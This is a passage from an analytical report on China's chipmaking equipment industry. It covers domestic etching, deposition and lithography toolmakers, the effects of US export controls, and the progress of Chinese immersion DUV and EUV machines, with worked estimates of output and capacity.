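If China buys about a third of the world's tools of each type, Chinese toolmakers' shares of their home market are roughly three times their global shares, or around 30% for etching and deposition. The industry association puts both above 40%, probably because it counts the number of machines rather than their value.

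In dry etching, which uses gases to cut patterns, AMEC and Naura each had about 5% of world sales in 2024, while American firms had 59%. AMEC's most advanced etcher is meant for 5 nm chips. Dexter relays a claim that the machine has passed TSMC's checks, but VietNamNet says TSMC is still evaluating it. TSMC's approval would be a better sign of quality than sales to Chinese fabs, which cannot always buy foreign machines.

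Naura has the broadest range of products. It makes more than 60% of the furnaces that SMIC uses for two heat treatments on its 28 nm lines. Its world share of tools that deposit a film by knocking atoms off a solid block onto the wafer rose from 1% in 2019 to 10% in 2024. Piotech's share of another kind of deposition at YMTC rose from 15% to 30%. But the most advanced chips depend on atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time, and Chinese firms had less than 1% of that market.

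ACM Research has a large order for cleaning tools for Hua Hong's 28 nm lines. Chinese-owned firms have 35% of the small market for machines that strip used resist, level with Japan. Most of that share comes from Mattson, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016, so the share is weak evidence of China's ability to develop such tools.

Chinese firms were weak for years in ion implanters, which fire ions into the silicon. They had lost market share in these tools before gaining 2.8 percentage points in 2025, their largest gain in any type of tool. In January 2026, ECNS's *Nation clears key hurdle in its chip manufacturing push* (2026) announced the first Chinese high-energy hydrogen implanter, built by the China Institute of Atomic Energy. The machine is for power chips, which switch high voltages, and will do little for processors. The article describes the machine's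 successful development but does not describe any sales.

Fabs in China buy about 25% of their measuring and inspection tools from domestic firms, up ten percentage points from 2022, according to Dexter. KLA, the American specialist in these tools, still earned $4 billion in China in its 2025 financial year. Dexter also gives a domestic share of 18% for lithography. That cannot be a share of spending, because Chinese firms have 0.2% of world lithography sales. It presumably counts simple machines for old chips.

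Most advanced photoresists come from Japan. The Chinese firm Zhuhai Cornerstone has made chipmaking chemicals, including resists, since 2022. A first batch is little evidence that a firm can supply a fab reliably, because the fab needs a resist to behave identically from one delivery to the next.

Cornerstone belongs to SiCarrier, the most ambitious of the Chinese toolmakers and the hardest to judge. The Shenzhen city government owns SiCarrier, which works closely with Huawei and concentrates on 7 nm and below. Investors recently paid $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary, which values that subsidiary alone at about $11 billion. SiCarrier claims to have tools in production or on trial at most of China's advanced fabs, but its sales and customers are unverified, according to American Affairs, which places it well behind AMEC in etching and Naura in deposition and heat treatment. At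 a trade fair in October 2025, SiCarrier presented software for designing circuit boards rather than the EUV breakthrough that had been rumoured.

### Why these tools were easier to replace than lithography machines

An etching or deposition machine treats the whole surface of a wafer at once, inside a sealed chamber. Keeping the gas, temperature and electric field even from centre to edge is hard, but the machine doesn't have to line anything up with the pattern already on the wafer. A lithography machine has to place dozens of exposures on each of hundreds of wafers an hour, each exposure within a few nanometres of the pattern below. It also needs optics that almost nobody can make. ASML has said it would effectively have to close if Carl Zeiss SMT, its only supplier of lenses and mirrors, stopped delivering for long.

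Fabs can also adopt the other tools gradually. A chip goes through many etching and deposition steps, some far less demanding than others, so a fab can try a new machine on an easy step and compare its results with a foreign machine's. Toolmakers depend on such trials. According to an earlier CSET report, a tool needs years of testing and feedback from buyers to reach a good yield and throughput, and Chinese firms struggled to find fabs willing to help. Lithography machines can also start on coarse layers, but SMIC has enough ASML machines for its 7 nm lines, so it has little reason to risk wafers on any others.

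Experience in simpler industries also helped. Naura makes solar-cell equipment too, which CSIS describes as similar to chipmaking equipment but less sophisticated. Within each type of chipmaking tool, Chinese firms also do better at the simpler kinds. In deposition, for example, they are strongest in the simpler kinds and nearly absent from the most precise one.

### Failed projects, corruption and price wars

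Some of the money went to projects that failed. Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry founded in 2017, promised 14 nm and 7 nm chips and an investment of 128 billion yuan. In December 2019 it held a ceremony for the arrival of its first ASML machine, and within weeks it pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan. Work stopped in 2020, the local government took over the site, and the company dismissed its staff in early 2021 without having sold a chip.

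Tsinghua Unigroup, then the parent company of YMTC, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 after years of borrowing to buy other firms. A court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption in May 2025. Investigators also opened a case in July 2022 against Ding Wenwu, who ran the Big Fund, and against managers at the company that handled the fund's investments. These cases caused delays as well as financial losses. American Affairs reports that the fund's third phase has paid out slowly because officials became cautious and the government reorganised its oversight.

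The toolmakers that do sell machines have also been undercutting one another. AMEC's sales rose 37% in 2025, but its gross margin fell to 39.2%. ACM's gross margin fell 5.7 percentage points to 44.4%, and Piotech's profit dropped 27% in the first half of the year. Nine out of ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, by 14% to 49%, but most did not improve their margins (Hsiao, 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Low prices help the fabs but leave the toolmakers with less to spend on research.

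### The call for a "Chinese ASML"

In early 2026 a group of Chinese industry leaders and academics criticised this fragmentation in the Chinese journal *Science and Technology Review*. The group included SMIC co-founder Wang Yangyuan, the chairmen of YMTC, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean, and professors from Tsinghua and Peking universities. They called China's chip industry "small, fragmented and weak", according to TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026). By their count it has about 3,600 chip designers, more than 100 design-software developers and over 180 makers of fab equipment.

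They argue that China has good components but nobody to combine them, so the state should create a Chinese equivalent of ASML, with central control over money and staff, and make its suppliers put the project before their own profits. An EUV machine contains more than 100,000 parts from about 5,000 suppliers, and ASML's main job is to make them work together. Chinese groups have reported breakthroughs in EUV lasers, moving stages and optics, but separately.

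A member of the chip forum SemiWiki translated their goals for 2030 in *Build China's ASML*:

- a self-reliant 28 nm industry
- stable production at 14 nm
- a first complete 7 nm line with only domestic suppliers, in trial operation

These goals are less ambitious than those of the 2015 roadmap, which projected Chinese EUV machines by the same date. SMIC's first 7 nm chip went on sale in 2021, so the plan leaves about nine years between making such chips on imported machines and a trial run without them. Even if the plan succeeds, a fully domestic line would be at least 12 years behind TSMC's.

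Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is aiming higher, at about 70% self-sufficiency by 2028. American Affairs describes a camp around Huawei competing with one around SMIC and the established toolmakers for state money, engineers and political support. None of the industry figures named as authors comes from Huawei, so their call for central coordination may also be an attempt to keep Huawei from taking that role.

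### Do export controls speed up or slow down replacement?

Critics of the US export controls say the controls have created the competitors they were meant to hold back. American Affairs argues that before October 2022 Chinese fabs did not want to risk their yields on inferior domestic tools, and that the American rules then acted as "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. It predicts that by 2028 half the tools in every new Chinese fab could be domestic, even without state support. CSET also thinks the controls almost certainly increased demand for Chinese equipment.

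CSIS distinguishes China's desire to replace foreign tools from its ability to do so. The desire predates the 2022 controls, as shown by the 2006 plan, the 2015 roadmap, the Big Fund's investment in AMEC in 2015 and $1.3 billion of state support for Naura in 2021. CSIS also found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. Its explanation is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed China but left its toolmakers with access to American parts and experts, which the controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off.

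CSIS admits that stockpiling could also explain the slowdown. Chinese fabs were buying extra foreign machines in case of further controls, so they had less need for domestic ones. The House committee found that China spent $38 billion with the five leading foreign toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. CSIS's data also leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts.

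Figures from after the CSIS study support the critics. Chinese firms' share of the machines rose by ten percentage points in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that the three big American toolmakers all earned a smaller share of their revenue in China that year. But most of the documented Chinese gains are in tools for 28 nm and older chips, which most Chinese fabs can still legally buy abroad. Fear of future controls explains those purchases, and YMTC's early search for substitutes, better than any existing ban does. China's 50% rule also contributed and, according to 이, so did a worldwide equipment shortage.

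American toolmakers say that lost sales leave them less to spend on research. Applied Materials estimated that by its 2025 financial year, restrictions had closed more than a fifth of the Chinese market to it. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) makes a similar case for chips. It estimates that a complete break with China would cost American firms $77 billion in sales in the first year, while Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion and most of the rest would go to South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and Europe. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no effect on innovation so far.

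The best statistical evidence comes from an older rule. In 2007 the United States restricted sales to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its draft list had 77 product categories, of which officials dropped 18 before the rule took effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the exempted ones:

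effect = change at firms that lost access − change at firms that did not

Subtracting the second group's change removes trends that affected both groups, such as China's rapid growth. The affected firms' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Domestic suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies.

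This is good evidence that controls make firms try harder, but it does not show whether they succeed. A patent application does not prove that a firm can build a machine that runs reliably in a fab, and the total value of these firms' imports of restricted goods from all countries still fell by more than half. Officials also did not choose the 18 exempted categories at random; they considered how useful each product was to the military and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The extra research came mainly from private firms, whereas state-owned companies accounted for 69% of the leading toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024. Studies of the Entity List disagree even on whether listed firms patent more or less.

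The controls have probably sped up the replacement of foreign tools that Chinese firms could already almost build, because they made fabs willing to test the Chinese versions. They have probably slowed the replacement of tools that Chinese firms still need foreign parts and expertise to build. The House committee wants to restrict exports of those parts too. Chinese toolmakers would then have to replace their foreign parts suppliers while still trying to replace ASML, KLA and Lam.

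## Chinese immersion lithography machines

SMIC uses immersion lithography machines to make its 7 nm chips, and CXMT uses them to make DRAM. Nearly all of the immersion machines in China came from ASML. For most of this century, Chinese firms have worked on replacements. In July 2026, after missing the official 2025 target, a state-owned company reportedly began producing immersion machines in small numbers. Its first customers are still testing them.

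### What an immersion scanner has to do

A scanner prints a wafer one section, or field, at a time. Each field measures at most 26 by 33 mm, and a 300 mm wafer needs about 90 of them, including partial fields at the edge. ASML's flagship immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour, which leaves about 0.12 seconds per field.

The light comes from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser that fires thousands of pulses a second. The pulses' wavelength has to stay almost constant, because the lens focuses other wavelengths at a slightly different height, which blurs the pattern. Their total energy has to stay constant too, or some lines come out wider than others.

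The lens shrinks the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size. The lens contains many large elements of very pure glass, and a small flaw in any of them distorts the image. The light also warms the glass, so the machine has to keep correcting the lens.

During an exposure the mask and the wafer move in opposite directions, the mask four times as fast, while a narrow strip of light sweeps across the field. The stage carrying the wafer then brakes, turns and speeds up for the next field, and it must stay within nanometres of its planned path throughout. ASML's machines have two wafer stages, so sensors can map the height and position of one wafer while the other is under the lens, and measuring takes hardly any time away from printing.

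Nozzles supply the film of water between lens and wafer and suck it away again as the wafer rushes past underneath. A bubble spoils the pattern, and a stray droplet can leave a mark on the resist. Evaporation also cools the wafer, and silicon shrinks by about 2.6 parts per million per degree. If a wafer cools by a hundredth of a degree, its edge, 150 mm from the centre, moves by

150 mm × 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 ≈ 4 nm

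Water droplets left on a wafer can cool it enough to make it shrink by more than the whole overlay error that ASML allows. ASML's NXT:1980i machines align the patterns of two layers to within 2.5 nm, even when different machines print them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. A scanner can correct for even shrinkage, but droplets cool the wafer in patches, so it shrinks unevenly.

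### ASML's path to 7 nm

ASML began selling KrF machines, which use a 248 nm krypton fluoride laser, in 1991, and dry ArF machines in 1998. It shipped its first immersion machine, the XT:1250i, in 2004. The NXT:1950i followed in 2009 and could make chips down to 22 nm with double patterning. The NXT:1980Di, released in 2015, was the first that AI Futures Project counts as capable of 7 nm. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018.

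ASML needed 11 years to get from its first immersion machine to one suitable for 7 nm, and 14 years before a customer used immersion to make 7 nm chips in volume. The wavelength stayed the same and water limits the numerical aperture to about 1.35, so the later improvements were mainly in overlay and speed. A new machine can match the resolution of an NXT:1980Di and still align layers far too inaccurately for multipatterning.

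### SMEE's missed targets

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002, when the 863 Program hired it to build a dry ArF machine. It fell well short of that goal, so the 02 Special Project renewed the effort in 2008. SMEE released a KrF machine in 2011 and earned about $50 million from it, then dropped it because too few fabs were interested.

SMEE's dry ArF machine for 90 nm chips, the SSA600, existed as a prototype in 2011 but hardly sold. According to TrendForce, SMEE claimed in May 2025 that the machine had entered mass production. An anonymous industry expert quoted in The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* repeats a rumour that the SSA600 worked so badly that Chinese fabs kept buying from ASML.

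SMEE's 28 nm immersion machine has had several false starts. In June 2020 the company said it would deliver the first one in 2021 or 2022, but TrendForce notes that the news soon faded. According to TrendForce (2025), SMEE shareholder Zhangjiang Group posted online in late 2023 that SMEE had succeeded, then retracted the claim. In December 2025 the science ministry announced it was buying an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number. Many people took it for the 28 nm model, but it was a KrF machine. At the 2026 SEMICON China trade fair, SMEE reportedly said the immersion machine was in the last stage of customer validation. That may be true, but The Insider's expert says the company has been promising it "in half a year" for about ten years.

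SMEE has done better with simpler products. Most of its machines went to packaging plants, which need much less precision, and in 2025 it moved that business into a new company, AMIES. In November 2026 it exhibited a new dry platform, with KrF and i-line (365 nm) versions, that is now in mass production. More than 90% of the key parts are Chinese, according to HK01's *國產化率破90%突破封鎖 新一代光刻機步入量產 關鍵部件全自主*. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports SMEE's claim that these machines have processed over 10 million wafers for leading Chinese chipmakers and are available more than 92% of the time.

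The 10 million is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts every pass through a machine, and a machine handles 100 wafers an hour, then

10,000,000 ÷ (100 × 8,760 hours × 0.92) ≈ 12 machine-years

A dozen machines would process that volume in a year. Still, if SMEE's figures are right, Chinese fabs have started using its machines regularly to print chips as well as package them.

### Why fabs would not use SMEE's machines

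A fab that can buy ASML scanners takes a large risk by using any others. A slow scanner delays the whole production line, and an inaccurate one is worse because the damage may not show until finished chips fail their tests, after thousands more wafers have gone through the same machine. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics rather than industrial engineers had tested the domestic machines, and that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

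This caution deprived SMEE of the data it needed to improve. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 1,000 hours. On one machine, it appears about every six weeks, and engineers may never find the cause. In a fleet of 300 machines, it appears about seven times a day under different conditions, and the pattern soon helps engineers identify the faulty part. Much of the evidence also has to come from the fab's engineers, who measure the wafers and know what the other machines did to them. SMEE had few machines in fabs, so it could collect little of the data that ASML gathered from the world's best chipmakers.

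Chinese fabs could also still buy immersion machines from ASML. Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026) summarises a September 2026 report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that wants a complete ban on such sales. CTS estimates that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 ASML immersion machines between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 were from the NXT:1980i family, including 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody can reconstruct the yearly figures from ASML's accounts, but the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* also found that China bought most of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024.

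CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so they can put off relying on domestic ones.

### Yuliangsheng and the trial at SMIC

The first Chinese-made immersion machine known to have reached a Chinese fab came from Yuliangsheng, a much younger company in Shanghai. It was apparently founded in 2022 and is an affiliate of SiCarrier. Former Huawei engineers reportedly work at both firms, although Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier.

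In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a lithography machine made by Yuliangsheng, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). The machine can print 28 nm chips with single exposures, and the plan was to use it in production lines from 2027. According to PhoneArena's *SMIC is testing the first Chinese-built immersion lithograhy machine*, the newspaper compared it to the NXT:1950i, which ASML designed for 32 nm chips. AI Futures Project rates the prototype slightly lower, at the level of ASML's machines from 2007, and expects the production model to be closer to the NXT:1950i.

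A year later SMIC was still testing the machines. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC had bought some and Huawei was trying them on its own lines, but both were using them for simpler chips than the AI processors the machines are meant for. UDN's *陸製自製DUV首度進自家產線測試 華為扮演統籌者角色*, which covers the same article, seems to make a stronger claim, that SMIC is using the machine to make 7 nm chips through multipatterning. Neither account gives a yield, and UDN adds that the machine may need years of tuning to match the productivity of ASML's.

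Unlike SMEE for most of its history, Yuliangsheng has the advantage of a powerful customer. Huawei invests in the suppliers and helps get their machines into fabs. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan describes Huawei's role as project management and says a prototype achieves nothing unless thousands of suppliers and customers work on it together. Lin also thinks testing on real production lines could make progress faster than outsiders expect.

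### Aishengna's first machines

The technology news site The Information first reported the new machines on 27 July 2026, and Reuters identified their maker as Aishengna in a story carried by The Standard (2026). Two state-owned shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). It has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, shares an address with Yuliangsheng, and has no website.

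The five machines planned for 2026 and the 20 for 2027 are meant for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Three days after the first report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five. In September the Financial Times reported a target of 12 machines by the end of the year, but named Yuliangsheng as the maker. Since Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, the two figures probably refer to the same programme, so adding them would count some machines twice.

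Reuters' source said that the machines need further testing after delivery and are far from matching ASML's. According to Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026), their resolution, throughput, overlay and long-term stability were still unknown in July. No such figures had come out by early December, nor had any report of a fab selling chips made on these machines.

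| Milestone | ASML | China | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First KrF machine | 1991 | 2011 (SMEE, later dropped) | 20 years |
| Dry ArF machine in production | 1998 | 2025 (SMEE's claim) | 27 years |
| First immersion machine in a customer's fab | 2004 | 2025 (Yuliangsheng) | 21 years |
| Immersion machine suitable for 7 nm | 2015 | None confirmed | At least 11 years |
| 7 nm chips in volume on such machines | 2018 | None | At least 8 years |

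The 21-year lag in immersion overstates the technical gap, because Yuliangsheng's machine is more advanced than ASML's first model was. China was also testing an immersion machine within months of SMEE's claim to be producing dry ArF machines, whereas ASML had sold dry ones for six years before it introduced an immersion model. Yuliangsheng can skip much of ASML's trial and error, but its engineers have had less practice with the parts that dry and immersion machines share.

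### Foreign lenses and lasers

Chinese suppliers are furthest behind in projection lenses and light sources. Yuliangsheng's machines reportedly use lenses from Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The Financial Times' sources suggest that Yuliangsheng could have found the lenses on China's second-hand market. Second-hand lenses may be enough for a few trial machines, but they seem unlikely to be enough for 20 new machines a year.

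Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for the lasers. Most of the parts in Aishengna's machines are Chinese, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). The reports do not name the critical parts that come from Japan, but the laser is an obvious candidate. Late deliveries from Chinese suppliers slowed production in 2026.

Huawei is funding domestic substitutes for foreign lenses and lasers. Its investment arm and a fund it backs have both invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, a lens maker that the optical-crystal company Castech spun off in 2022. The investment arm also backs Beijing RSLaser, which has supplied lasers for SMEE's older machines and reportedly for its 28 nm one. China's immersion scanners will not be fully domestic until a lens and a laser from these companies work in a production machine.

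### How many wafers the machines could print

A machine's contribution depends on how many wafers it handles in an hour, r, the share of time it runs, u, and the number of times each wafer has to pass through it, n. A month has about 730 hours, so

wafers per month = r × u × 730 ÷ n

Take 140 wafers an hour, 80% uptime and 40 passes for a 7 nm chip:

140 × 0.8 × 730 ÷ 40 ≈ 2,000 wafers a month

The 40 passes are reasonable, though perhaps slightly high. ASML's count for a 7 nm chip was 34, and a fab can print the coarsest layers on dry machines. An uptime of 80% is below what SMEE claims for its dry scanners, which are simpler and have been in use for longer. The speed is a guess at less than half that of ASML's flagships, but a machine on trial may be much slower than that.

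As a rough check, CTS estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year. Each chip has two dies, and a wafer holds about 80 dies, of which 16 work at a 20% yield. Making 100,000 chips a year would therefore take about 1,000 wafers a month, half the result above. CTS gives its estimate as a minimum, but 2,000 wafers a month from a new Chinese machine still looks optimistic.

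The table applies the formula to the five machines planned for 2026 and to the 25 that Aishengna would have made by the end of 2027.

| Wafers per hour | Uptime | One machine | 5 machines | 25 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 (ASML's flagships) | 80% | 4,800 a month | 24,000 | 120,000 |
| 140 | 80% | 2,000 | 10,000 | 51,000 |
| 70 | 80% | 1,000 | 5,100 | 26,000 |
| 70 | 60% | 770 | 3,800 | 19,000 |
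| 30 | 50% | 270 | 1,400 | 6,800 |

In the second row, 25 machines could print more 7 nm wafers than the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues estimated for all of SMIC's advanced lines at the end of 2025. In the last row, they would add only about 15% to that capacity. Output is proportional to both speed and uptime, so a machine with half the speed and half the uptime produces a quarter as much. The number of machines is therefore a poor guide to how many chips China could make unless their speed and uptime are also known.

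The calculation also assumes that the machines are accurate enough for every layer, which is unlikely at first. SMIC could instead use them for the coarser layers and keep its ASML machines for the finest lines. If 15 of the 40 passes were coarse, one machine running at 140 wafers an hour could handle those passes for about 5,500 wafers a month. That would free time on SMIC's ASML machines and raise output, but every wafer would still depend on ASML. Some of the 25 machines will also go to CXMT and Hua Hong rather than SMIC.

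### Compared with ASML's output

ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year, but the trade publication Capacity estimates that it will be able to make 169 in 2027. Aishengna's 20 would then be about 12% of ASML's number, not the 15% that this year's output suggests. If Aishengna's machines print 140 wafers an hour and ASML's 330, with the same uptime, the shares of printing capacity are smaller still:

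2026: (5 × 140) ÷ (130 × 330) ≈ 1.6%

2027: (20 × 140) ÷ (169 × 330) ≈ 5%

These percentages are slightly too low, because not every machine ASML sells is a flagship. They are still small for news that cut ASML's market value by about $44 billion in a day. Investors may have been thinking of later years, when Chinese fabs might buy fewer Dutch machines.

The Swiss bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project expects commercial 7 nm production on these machines in the mid-2030s. That date is later partly because fabs have to learn to use the machines once they are built.

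China would need its own immersion machines much sooner if it lost access to ASML. Aishengna plans to make 20 machines in 2027, and at that rate it would need more than four years to replace the 89 NXT:1980i machines that CTS thinks China imported in 2025. The roughly 350 ASML immersion scanners already running in China are a bigger problem. @lithos_graphein (2026) asks in *Lithography War* what will happen to them if the MATCH Act stops ASML from supplying parts and service. Aishengna would need more than 17 years to replace them all at the same rate, even if each of its machines were as fast as the one it replaced.

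## The Chinese EUV lithography project

Multipatterning on immersion machines is unlikely to take Chinese chipmakers far beyond SMIC's current processes, so they need EUV. A government project in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but as of October 2026 there was no report that it had made a working chip. Several start-ups and research institutes are also developing light sources and optics.

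### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine makes its light from hot tin. In ASML's design, a nozzle in a vacuum chamber releases 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 µm across. A carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice, as Hardwareluxx's *Lichtquelle zur Chipfertigung* explains. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. The second turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma reaches about 200,000 °C and gives off EUV light. The laser needs an output of tens of thousands of watts.

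A large curved mirror, the collector, focuses part of this light at a point called the intermediate focus, where the light passes from the source into the rest of the machine. ASML measures the power of its sources there.

More mirrors then direct the light onto the mask. A transparent mask would absorb EUV light, so the mask is also a mirror, with the circuit pattern on top in an absorbing material. The last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern and projects it onto the wafer.

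The thin layers in each mirror alternate between silicon and molybdenum. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are just thick enough for these reflections to reinforce one another. Even so, a good mirror reflects only about 70%. If the light meets ten mirrors and the mask after the intermediate focus, the share that reaches the wafer is

0.70^11 ≈ 2%

A 600 W source therefore delivers only about 12 W to the wafer. If each surface reflected 65% instead, only 0.65^11, or about 0.9%, of the light would reach the wafer, and a toolmaker would need a source more than twice as powerful to print at the same speed.

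The resist is also a difficulty because EUV light exposes it with fewer photons (the smallest units of light). A photon at 13.5 nm carries about 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nm, so the same dose of energy contains about a fourteenth as many. With so few photons, the amount of light reaching each tiny spot varies by chance, and some lines come out ragged or broken. A resist that needs more light reduces these errors but slows the machine down.

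| Part | What volume production requires |
|---|---|
| Droplets and laser | Two accurate hits on each of 50,000 droplets a second, for months |
| Light source | 250 W at the intermediate focus in 2019, about 600 W in the newest machines |
| Collector | Loss of less than 0.05% of its reflectivity per billion pulses |
| Mirrors | About 70% reflectivity, and roughness far below the width of an atom |
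| Mask | No defects large enough to print, since every chip would inherit them |
| Resist | High sensitivity with very few random errors |
| Whole machine | Running more than 85% of the time |

The limit for the collector is stricter than it looks. Each blast throws out tin that can settle on the mirror, and at 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take less than six hours. In 100 days of constant running there are 432 billion pulses, which leaves

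(1 − 0.0005)^432 ≈ 81%

of the original reflectivity. A collector that got dirty ten times as fast would keep only about 11%.

### ASML's path from 1997 to 2019

According to VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first results of EUV lithography in 1986 to an audience that hardly believed them. American national laboratories took up the idea. When the US government stopped funding their programme, Intel formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the laboratories in 1997. ASML joined the consortium in 1999.

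| Year | Milestone | Source power around then |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Intel forms EUV LLC | |
| 2001 | ASML starts work on a prototype | |
| 2006 | ASML ships demonstration tools to two research centres | About 10 W (2007) |
| 2008 | One of these tools makes the first EUV test chips | |
| 2010 | First pre-production machine, the NXE:3100, goes to Samsung | Up to 11 W (2012) |
| 2013 | First production model ships | About 40 W |
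| 2017 | First high-volume model, the NXE:3400B, ships | 125 to 150 W |
| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC sell the first products with EUV-made chips | 250 W |

Sources disagree about when ASML built its first working EUV prototype. ASML told Reuters for *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) that it did so in 2001. VerWey writes that ASML only assigned a small team to build one that year, and that the work took five more years. EUV LLC also built a prototype before it closed in 2004, which may have added to the confusion.

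By 2005 many people in the industry had lost faith in EUV. VerWey lists the remaining problems: weak and short-lived light sources, defects in masks, mirrors that wore out, and resists that were not sensitive or precise enough. One keynote speaker predicted that nobody would ever make a profit printing wafers with EUV. Canon gave up in 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML ran short of money, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to put in a total of $6 billion in return for research and shares.

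### Why the light source took so long

The light source was the last major obstacle. ASML's demonstration tools made plasma with an electric discharge instead of a laser and reached about 10 W. The laser-driven sources in early NXE:3100 machines delivered up to 11 W while exposing wafers in 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Over the five years to 2012, the industry changed its method but gained almost no usable power. It then took about six years to get from 11 W to between 125 and 150 W. These measurements were taken under different conditions, so the growth rates are approximate.

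More power also made the other problems worse, because a stronger laser throws more debris at the collector and heats everything around it. ASML bought the source maker Cymer to speed up the work and relied on Trumpf, a German company, for the laser. Trumpf says the laser drew on more than 40 years of research and more than 20 years of work with ASML (Kuo, 2026, *Trumpf builds EUV moat with 40 years of chip tech*).

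High power in short tests has not been enough to put the EUV light source made by Gigaphoton, the Japanese laser maker that was Cymer's main rival, in any commercial scanner. Gigaphoton reached 92 W in June 2014, according to Laser Focus World's *Gigaphoton achieves 92W EUV light source output at 4.2 percent CE* (2014), and 118 W later that year, though the second figure came from a ten-minute test. By then ASML, the only company still building EUV scanners, owned Cymer. Gigaphoton's test power was higher than ASML's machines in fabs achieved two years later.

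ASML is still improving its machines. The newest use 600 W light sources and process about 220 wafers an hour, and its engineers have run a 1,000 W source that could raise output to 330 by 2030, according to Jacobs, in *ASML pushes EUV power to 1,000 watts*. A Chinese machine with a 250 W source could still make advanced chips, since ASML's customers began with that much power, but it would make fewer of them.

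### The Shenzhen prototype

When Reuters revealed the Chinese machine in December 2025, it was generating EUV light and undergoing tests but had not made a working chip. A team that included former ASML engineers had finished it early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it.

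ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. The Shenzhen team failed to match that size, then made its prototype many times larger to get more power, and it now fills almost a whole factory floor. That does not matter in a laboratory, but cleanroom space is expensive, so a fab would want a much smaller machine.

Many of the parts are foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines. It also buys parts made by ASML's suppliers, using second-hand markets and sometimes chains of intermediary companies. Some parts reportedly come from Nikon and Canon. Banks and other owners regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and Reuters found older ASML lithography machines in Chinese auction listings as late as October 2025.

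About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus. Taking a component apart can reveal how it fits together and what it has to do, but much less about how the manufacturer polished a mirror or kept a nozzle from clogging. Soviet engineers could similarly trace a chip's wiring without learning how to make the chip.

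The optics are the weakest part. Reuters' sources attribute this to the difficulty of getting mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so most of the salvaged machines must be DUV models. Their stages, sensors and electronics might be useful, but their glass lenses would not.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. "Working chips" could mean a handful of test chips. ASML's demonstration tools made test chips in 2008, and customers first sold products with EUV-made chips 11 years later.

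All of this comes from anonymous sources. Two people with knowledge of the project supplied most of the details, and others confirmed some of them. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not comment. The account is believable because it includes failures as well as successes. However, nobody has published the machine's resolution, operating hours or power, so "generating EUV light" could mean 1 W or 100 W.

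### Reports from 2026

Little more became public in the following year. In July 2026, The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters story, still described the EUV prototype as years from production. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the prototype had made no chips.

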